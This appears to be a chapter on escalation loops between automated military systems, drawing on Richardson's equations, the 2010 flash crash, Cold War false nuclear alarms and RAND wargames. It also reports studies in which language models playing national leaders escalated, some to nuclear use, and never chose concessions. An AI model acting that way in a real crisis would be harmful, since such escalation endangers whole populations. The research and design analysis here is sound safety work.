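Unlike the airliners that the Vincennes and the Iranian missile unit shot down, an armed opponent can fight back, and the first side then takes its response as a new warning of attack. Two commands that each correct their own mistakes can therefore still form a larger loop in which each side's hostile acts provoke more from the other.

### Richardson's equations

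The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races with two equations. Let $x$ and $y$ be the armament levels of two countries:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ay - mx + g \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = bx - ny + h$$

Here $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms, and $m$ and $n$ measure how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it. The constants $g$ and $h$ are standing grievances, which push a country to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Richardson was thinking of races that last years, but the equations can also describe a crisis that lasts minutes if $x$ and $y$ stand for the intensity of hostile action. Unlike the variables in the Kuramoto model, which are positions in a decision cycle, $x$ and $y$ are amounts and can grow without limit.

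If the second country held its arms at $y$, the first would settle at $x = (ay+g)/m$. One extra unit of $y$ therefore raises $x$ by $a/m$, and each extra unit of $x$ raises $y$ by $b/n$. A full exchange multiplies the original unit by $ab/mn$, so the race dies down only if

$$mn > ab$$

Substituting a disturbance proportional to $e^{\lambda t}$ into the equations leads to the same condition. It gives $(\lambda+m)(\lambda+n) = ab$, and both solutions for $\lambda$ are real, so without delay the race never oscillates. Both are negative if $mn > ab$, but if $mn < ab$ one is positive and the disturbance can grow.

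The grievances affect the level at which armaments settle, but not whether the race is stable. With $m = n = 1$ and $a = b = 0.8$, two countries with grievances of 1 settle at an armament level of 5, and two with grievances of 10 settle at 50. Bitter enemies can therefore be stable at a high level of arms, and a race can be unstable between countries with little against each other if each overreacts. A restrained country can also stabilise a race with an aggressive one, because stability depends on $a$ and $b$ only through their product.

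### How delay slows a runaway

The following calculation is original and its numbers are invented. Let $m = n = 1$ and $a = b = 1.2$, so that each full exchange multiplies a disturbance by 1.44. If both countries start level, their arms grow at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time. Now suppose each country learns of the other's arms $d$ units late but feels its own costs at once. The growth rate then satisfies

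$$\lambda = -1 + 1.2\,e^{-\lambda d}$$

| Reaction delay | Growth rate | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 23 |
| 20 | 0.009 | 80 |

Every response in this loop makes matters worse, so a late response postpones the harm, whereas in a corrective loop it can increase the error. If one unit of time is a minute, two commands that react instantly take three and a half minutes to double their hostility. Commands that react after five minutes take 23 minutes, which may be long enough for a telephone call between governments.

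Delay never stops this runaway, because each exchange is still larger than the last. It also can't start one in this model, because the race settles whenever $mn$ is greater than $ab$, however late the reactions are. Automation that only made both sides faster would leave a stable confrontation stable but give people less time to interrupt an unstable one.

The result depends on which information arrives late, and delay does not protect a government that is also slow to notice what its own actions cost. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, by Faria and Martynyuk (2026), delays every response, including each country's response to its own costs. Two countries with $a = b = 0.8$ would then go into growing swings once the delay passed 0.87 units. This is the $\pi/2$ limit of the delay equation, with $m + a$ as the gain. Faria and Martynyuk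 also found that an earlier analysis had put the critical delay three times too high. In the example with $a = b = 1.2$, delaying everything by 5 units makes the swings grow at about 0.29 per unit, faster than the race grows with no delay.

The gap between the two sides can oscillate even when only their information about each other is delayed. At a delay of 5 time units, any initial gap changes direction about every 6 units and grows at a rate of about 0.01 per unit, so each side would repeatedly fall behind.

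The most important omission from the equations is the fear of losing by waiting. If the first side to strike gains a large advantage, a commander who expects late information has a reason to act before it arrives. $a$ and $b$ would then rise with the delay. At a delay of 5, they would have to rise from 1.2 to about 3.3 to bring the growth rate back to 0.2. The equations also leave out negotiations and any limit on weapons.

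### The flash crash of 2010

The best-measured case of runaway feedback between automated systems occurred in the US stock market on 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators reconstructed it from trading records in a joint report that September.

An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software holds contracts only briefly, were among the first buyers. Their programs soon began selling the contracts on, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster.

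The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes, then another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. The exchange's safeguards then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to rise.

The 9 per cent rule could not have caused a runaway in volume by itself. If each contract the program sold led to $r$ resales, that sale would add $1+r$ trades to the volume and prompt $0.09(1+r)$ further sales. That number exceeds 1 only if traders resell each contract more than ten times. The selling program and the traders' software could each pass ordinary tests and still be unstable together.

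The cause of the crash, and who contributed most to it, remain disputed. Andrei Kirilenko and other economists concluded that high-frequency traders did not start it but made it worse. A trader in London later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that day intending to cancel them. Neither the economists' conclusion nor the guilty plea undermines the evidence that automated selling increased in response to the volume that automated trading created.

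### From flash crash to flash war

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre argues that autonomous weapons could produce a "flash war", in which rival systems react to each other and escalate before people can intervene. Competition pushes each side to make its systems faster. Each side also keeps its software secret, so nobody can test the two systems together beforehand. No outside authority can halt both militaries the way a stock exchange can halt trading during a flash crash.

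CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that such claims come from literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames, none of which tests them. It also argues that better information could calm a crisis, and that software trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. But it also means that engineers have little real data to train the software on. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) warns that an early-warning system trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one.

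CSIS ran an experiment in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear power in a crisis with a rival. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups, only one of which knew how far the rival had integrated AI. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 that covered diplomacy, information, economics and military force. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and no player relied on military options alone.

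With 29 players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also varied what people knew about the rival's AI, while the flash-war argument is about machines that act before people can choose. Each player had time to consider a menu of options, and the organisers had scripted the rival's moves. The result is evidence against the idea that uncertainty about a rival's AI makes experienced people reckless early in a crisis, but it provides little evidence about the effects of machine speed.

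A stronger objection to the analogy is that markets and wars differ physically. Trading programs act within milliseconds and all respond to the same prices, and a sale needs no fuel or travel time. A missile takes minutes to arrive, a ship may take days, and both sides run out of weapons. The analogy is closest in cyber and electronic warfare, where, as the Sasakawa Peace Foundation notes, a defender has to let machines react by themselves. The analogy also understates the danger, because exchanges could cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices after the flash crash, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed.

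AI could also speed up escalation even if people still make every decision. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and amplify blind spots in their thinking.

### The false nuclear warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Nuclear forces have long had the elements of a fast opposing loop. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States and Russia both keep missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning. Three false warnings in the last decade or so of the Cold War tested the checks meant to prevent a mistaken launch.

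On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found that none had detected a missile, and called off the alert within minutes.

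On 3 June 1980, displays that should have read zero began to show changing numbers of incoming missiles because a faulty computer chip was putting the digit 2 in place of some of the zeros. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers followed no sensible pattern, different command posts saw different figures, and the sensors reported no missiles. Three days later the fault recurred, and the crews started their engines again.

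The third alarm, a Soviet one, came just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a siren sounded in a bunker near Moscow and a screen showed a launch warning (World Economic Forum, 2018). The satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he also distrusted the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably set off the warning.

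In the two American cases, officers could consult sensors that did not share the fault. The Patriot crews of 2 April 2003 had no such check because several stations had the same false track. Petrov had less information and made his judgement before ground radar could confirm it. Much of his story comes from his own interviews. Podvig (2025) cautions that there are almost no documents on nuclear accidents and that most of what is known comes from semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews, though the most serious incidents have probably come to light.

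There is no public evidence that any of the three warnings set off a matching alert on the other side. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter about the 1979 alarm, but only after the press had reported it. In 1983, Petrov's report stopped the alarm before Soviet forces visibly reacted. People corrected the errors, and the two countries' loops did not amplify them. *The Hazards of Operations Involving Nuclear Weapons during the Cold War* concludes that no such false alarm posed a large danger of accidental war.

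The two sides' alerts came closer to reinforcing each other in November 1983, during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, noticed but advised against raising American readiness in return. In Richardson's terms, Perroots set the American response to zero for one exchange. A presidential advisory board later judged the decision fortunate but ill-informed, because Perroots did not know how alarmed the Soviet side might be. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared an attack.

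### False alarms during a crisis

A false alarm is more dangerous when people already expect an attack. *Nuclear close calls* describes an incident during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. A guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases. Faulty equipment at a base in Wisconsin sounded the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots believed war was beginning because commanders had told them there would be no practice alerts.

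Formal procedures can have the same effect. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, in *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"*, describe American rules under which, in times of high tension, a positive indication from one tactical sensor system is enough for a high-confidence warning. The loss of a sensor to presumed enemy action also counts as an indication. The lower standard helps a command react to a real attack that begins by destroying its radars, but it also raises the loop's gain when accidents and equipment failures are most likely to look hostile.

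Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's data on false alarms to estimate the risk for a country that launches its missiles on warning, before any enemy warhead lands. They calculated about a 50 per cent chance that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack would occur during a lengthy crisis.

Overlapping alarms are one way routine faults can become so dangerous. The Center for Defense Information counted 20,784 false indications of missile attack on the United States between 1977 and 1984. More than 5 per cent needed a second look, or about 130 serious alarms a year. Suppose a command treats a serious alarm as an attack if a second one arrives before officers have resolved the first. The table illustrates the chance of at least one overlap in 30 days if alarms arrive independently. Wallace and colleagues used a different method.

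| Time to resolve an alarm | 130 serious alarms a year | 260 serious alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1% | 5% |
| 1 hour | 15% | 47% |

Doubling the number of alarms roughly quadruples the expected number of overlaps, because there are twice as many first alarms and each is twice as likely to overlap with a second. If one side's alert causes the other to move forces, and those movements set off more alarms, the danger grows faster than the number of alarms. But real alarms may not be independent, and officers who resolve most of them in a minute or two would rarely face an overlap.

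The 50 per cent estimate therefore applies only to a long crisis under a launch-on-warning policy. It is the chance of a sufficiently severe alarm, after which a leader could still decide not to launch. The Cold War record does not show how often leaders would have held back, because none of the three best-known alarms happened during an acute crisis like that of 1962.

### RAND's wargame on thinking machines

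*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) reports a wargame about escalation between forces with AI. In its future scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance a China that dominated East Asia, and all four countries had autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, who led the study, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would cause escalation at machine speed.

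In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the moves, the United States first launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system, but this had little effect. Japan and the United States then held an exercise with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China only watched. Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed.

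China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

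RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The sequence of moves suggests two further causes. The blockade confused the allies because they could not tell what the AI's purpose was, and China may have considered unmanned targets low-risk because nobody would die. The allies then chose to sink a crewed submarine, which Wong said made it "a different game."

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's summary, RAND argues that a side with human decision-makers and mostly unmanned forces is less likely to escalate, because people can pause and its losses are easier to accept. RAND considers a side that lets machines decide but has people in the line of fire the most likely to escalate. In the game, the allies resembled the first side and China the second. The allies' more cautious arrangement lost them the initiative and let China choose when to escalate.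 All this comes from one game, and different players might have made different moves.

### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days of interaction among eight fictional nations, all played by the same language model in each run. Each day, every nation chose among 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, running each combination ten times. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. Rivera and colleagues note in a policy brief that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback.

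Those models are now mainly of historical interest, and later work showed how much depended on their settings. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral starting situation with a small model. Removing almost all randomness from its choices cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. Even then, nations escalated somewhat over the 14 days. Fewer than 50 words of instructions can evidently determine whether the same software has a high or a low gain.

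In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) staged longer contests between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each turn, each side predicted the other's move and announced what it intended to do. Both then acted at the same time, sometimes differently from what they had announced. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident.

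| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Two of the three all-out wars were accidents in which GPT-5.2 picked a lesser nuclear action and the program turned it into a full exchange.

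Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Richardson's equations omit this effect, the fear of losing by waiting. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The games also produced restraint. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory. When Claude played against itself in a different scenario, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. There was only one game of each kind, but the contrast suggests that stability depends on both players and their situation, so a model that is restrained against its own copy may still escalate against another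 model.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found more restraint. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. They found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the organisers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives may cause escalation more than the models' dispositions do. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way.

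### Whether simulated play predicts conduct

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), uses questions instead of an interactive game, which yields many more responses. Eight models answered questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 per cent. Most of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when the country they were advising was North Korea.

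The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. A staff that asked such a model the same question twice could get different advice, and two rival staffs using the same model might get different readings of the same event.

Fewer studies compare models with people. A 2024 study led by Max Lamparth put national security experts and language models through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Their choices overlapped considerably, but the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers first had them simulate a discussion among the players. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds, which matters if the outcome of a crisis depends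 on who makes the decisions.

The experts were also playing a game in which they knew nobody would die, and League and Dawson point out that games give human players a strong bias towards action. No leaders have fought a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed rival, so there is no real behaviour to compare with either group's. The simulations are better evidence that changing the wording, deadline or objective can alter a model's behaviour than they are of how often a real crisis would end in nuclear use.

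Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform military plans or policy without an auditable case for its safety. Matlin holds that such games are best used for now to expose faults in AI systems that might influence decisions. One of the five failures Matlin identifies is escalation through the referee. In Rivera and colleagues' design, the referee was a language model that summarised the state of the world at the end of each day, and every nation acted on that summary the next morning. If the summary described a routine exercise as a provocation, all eight nations would respond as if it were one.

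## Design measures that keep the loop stable

In Richardson's model, one side can calm a confrontation alone. If one of the two countries in the runaway example cuts its response from 1.2 to 0.8, the product of the two responses falls to 0.96 and the arms race levels off. Commands can also change when they act, what evidence they act on, and how people and machines divide the work. Each change has drawbacks, and some can make the loop less stable.

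### Limits on the rate of action

A command can tolerate a long delay if it makes no new correction until it has seen the result of the last one. The battery that corrected its threshold continuously, with a gain of 0.5 per minute and a delay of 4 minutes, produced growing swings. If it instead removes half the error it sees and then waits 4 minutes before correcting again, the threshold moves from 68 to 64, 62 and 61 within 12 minutes and never overshoots. However, the battery stays too cautious while it waits. It also needs a time limit on the wait, or one lost report will stop all further corrections.

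A cap on automatic engagements limits the damage from a runaway but does not prevent one. Suppose a fault fills the screen with 15 false tracks, and the battery may engage only three automatically before an officer must examine the rest. The battery then fires at three false tracks instead of 15. In a real raid of 15 missiles, however, it cannot engage the other 12 until the officer has examined them, and an opponent who learns of the cap can use it up by sending three cheap decoys first.

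### Market circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* halts trading on a stock market after a large fall. US exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, as Vereckey recounts in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent, stops again at 13 per cent, and ends for the day at 20 per cent. The pause gives investors time to find out whether prices are falling because of news or only because other people are selling.

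The first circuit-breaker limit halted US trading four times in March 2020. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile just after each reopening, and that the gap between buying and selling quotes widened. But trading volume rose, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The study concluded that, on balance, the halts were stabilising.

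China's market-wide circuit breakers performed worse in January 2016. They stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Prices reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rules. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility.

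One explanation is the *magnet effect*, in which an approaching halt makes itself more likely. Investors who fear being unable to sell during the pause sell before it begins, which pushes the price towards the limit. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives this effect from a model of investors' behaviour and presents market data that support it. China's two limits were only 2 percentage points apart, so investors returning from the first pause had good reason to sell quickly. The first two American limits are 6 points apart, and in March 2020 prices never reached the second. The evidence therefore supports some designs better than others, though *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) calls circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied".

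### A military pause when the opponent does not pause

A military can usually pause only its own forces, so it has to choose which actions can wait. For example, a ship could keep shooting at incoming missiles but need a senior officer's approval to attack the base that launched them. Annett and Giordano propose a similar rule, requiring a human decision at set thresholds of escalation, but do not test it.

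The military must also be able to survive an attack during the pause and respond afterwards. If its missiles sit in the open, its commanders will want to fire before the pause begins, which is a military form of the magnet effect. An opponent might also trigger the pause with false tracks and then attack. Keeping the trigger secret would make this harder, but the opponent would then be less likely to recognise the pause as restraint.

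### Independent evidence

A second check catches only the errors that the first check does not share. Let $c$ be the chance that misleading evidence makes every reviewer miss a wrong shot. Let $r$ be the chance that a reviewer misses it for some other reason. With $n$ reviewers, the chance that all of them miss it is

$$P_n = c + (1-c)\,r^n$$

The table applies this to reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of wrong shots.

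| Share of misses with a common cause | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| One-tenth | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Half | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If half the misses have a common cause, even a hundred reviewers would let 5 per cent of wrong shots through.

Two officers who read the same screen can correct each other's mistakes but not the computer's. Suppose the computer labels one friendly aircraft in 100 as a missile, and each officer misreads a correct label 2 per cent of the time. One officer alone would mistake about 3 per cent of friendly aircraft for missiles. If both officers must agree, that falls to about 1 per cent, and adding a third officer would barely lower it.

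Asking a second leading AI model to check the first may add little, because separately developed systems can make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers working separately from the same specification wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch an interceptor. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes.

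A sensor that works on a different physical principle is a better check, because a fault that produces a false radar reading may not affect an infrared camera. But if each sensor independently detects 95 per cent of missiles and the battery fires only when both agree, it will engage only 90 per cent of them. Adding a third independent sensor and requiring any two to agree raises detection to 99.3 per cent. If each sensor has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, this rule also reduces false alarms to 0.03 per cent. An attack can remove this advantage, for instance by disabling the data link that carries all three sensors' reports.

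### Settings between manual and automatic

*Graded authority* lets a command automate some steps of an engagement and leave others to people. Kahn and colleagues describe how this works on Aegis, where the crew can switch on individual rules for querying transponders, identifying tracks and removing clutter from the screen. The crew can limit the transponder rule to one area. Separate settings let the system recommend an engagement or carry it out, so the crew can collect evidence faster without giving up the decision to fire.

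In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments on how far to automate a task. More automation improved performance while the machine worked, but people coped worse when it failed. This harm was most likely when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing actions. The finding favours letting machines identify targets while people decide whether to engage them, although defending against attacks that leave no time for approval may still require a fully automatic setting.

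Civil aviation offers less guidance on whether the human or the machine should have final authority. According to Kahn and colleagues, Airbus aircraft prevent pilots from exceeding set limits, whereas Boeing aircraft warn pilots but let them override the limits. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records. Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can work if designers apply it consistently and pilots understand it.

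Each extra setting is also something operators can forget. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably entered "33" to descend at 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. Airbus later changed the display so that the two settings looked different. The effect of the order to ready the launchers on 2 April 2003 also depended on a mode that the person giving it had overlooked.

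### Automation that adapts to workload

*Adaptive automation* shifts tasks to the machine when people are busy and returns some to them when they are not. In 2009, Raja Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser tested it on people who supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles. With adaptive automation, the participants noticed more changes in the situation and reported a lower workload than when the same automation was always on or never on.

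Temporarily handing an automated task back to people can also keep them alert. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had participants monitor an automated engine system while they did other tasks. Participants who took over the engine task for 10 minutes partway through then detected significantly more of the automation's failures than those who had only monitored it.

Badly chosen switching points can make tasks oscillate between the operator and the software. Suppose the software takes three tasks from an operator who has more than eight, and returns them when the operator has fewer than eight. An operator with nine tasks drops to six, gets three back, and is at nine again. Designers can prevent this with hysteresis, a deliberate gap between the two switching points. If the software returns the tasks only when the operator has fewer than five, the operator stays at six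 and the switching stops.

Adaptive automation gives the machine the most authority when people have the least time to supervise it. If the machine then fails, people must take over when they are already busiest. Kahn and colleagues describe how ice disrupted the speed readings of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, which shut off the autopilot. The crew, suddenly flying by hand amid many warnings, stalled the aircraft and crashed. Adaptive automation therefore needs a way to return tasks gradually, and crews need practice in taking them back.

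### Planting known faults

Trainers can keep people checking a reliable machine by adding errors for them to find. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. In the earlier toy model of trust, a crew whose computer erred in 1 per cent of cases eventually stopped checking and missed all 10 errors per 1,000 cases. If trainers planted errors in another 4 per cent of cases, trust would settle at 0.39 and the crew would miss about four of the 10 real errors. This assumes the crew cannot tell planted errors from real ones.

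Experiments support the idea but also show its limits. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but this did not reliably prevent them from following a wrong diagnosis. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people searching for rare targets short bursts of practice in which targets were common. The participants then missed fewer rare targets but raised more false alarms, so the practice mainly made them more willing to report a target.

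Planting faults in a live weapon system is dangerous. The software has to cancel any planted target that a crew approves, and a crew that expects tests may dismiss a real attack as a test. The false nuclear warning of 1979 began when data from a simulated attack entered the live system, so planted faults are safest in a separate trainer.

### Displaying confidence

A decision aid that displays a confidence level for each recommendation can help people decide which ones to check. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 on 30 instructor pilots, who used an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw its confidence level change during the flight. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

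Better-calibrated trust does not always lead to better decisions. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI system but did not make the joint decisions more accurate. The cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for the people, so they had little to add when its confidence was low. Confidence scores can also mislead if the situation differs from the AI's training data. A classifier that was not trained on a certain type of friendly aircraft may label one a missile with 99 per cent confidence.

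### Asking for a judgement first

A person who must record a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation cannot simply copy it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this rule along with other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. These methods reduced overreliance compared with explaining the advice, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

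Requiring people to record a provisional answer before they see the AI's can make them ignore good advice. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

A randomised trial by Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders directly. In the trial, 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases using a language model or conventional resources.

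| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician's assessment first, then the AI's | 82% |
| AI's assessment first, then the clinician's | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

The AI helped in either order, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. When a machine is usually right, protecting people's independence may do little for the average score. It can still be worthwhile for a weapon, where a few wrong approvals matter more than the average, but a crew with ten seconds to decide does not have time to make two assessments.

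In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Few of the experiments resembled combat, but the finding is a reason to test whether a human check adds safety before assuming that it does.

### Hotlines and advance notice

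Two opponents can weaken the loop between them by explaining their actions before the other side responds. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year. A hotline has to be faster than the escalation it is meant to stop. In the earlier runaway example with instant reactions, if leaders needed 20 minutes to arrange a call, hostility would grow about fiftyfold in that time.

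A hotline also fails if one side doesn't answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Advance notice of an exercise avoids this problem because it arrives before anyone is alarmed. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends extending such notices to exercises with autonomous systems. It also recommends de-alerting, which means keeping nuclear weapons at lower readiness so that they take longer to launch. De-alerting gives leaders more time to check a warning, but a government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has reason to refuse.

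In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) said they would sign the memorandum "as soon as possible". Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that military officials discussed further channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Neither government appears to have announced a signing by early December.

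### Promises of human control

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* notes that their wording varies. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A US report of May 2026 went further by including a commitment to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Human involvement in the informing stage matters because the best-known false nuclear warnings began with bad information, and a president with full control of the decision could still launch because an AI system had misread a satellite image.

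As of July 2026, nuclear-armed states had no agreed definitions and were not discussing how to put the principle into practice, according to the Arms Control Association. The European Leadership Network suggests that, at a minimum, leaders should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* called for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits.

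A newer understanding covers more than nuclear weapons. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Under Bessent's wording, one human approval at the start of a campaign might be enough, even if machines chose every later target.

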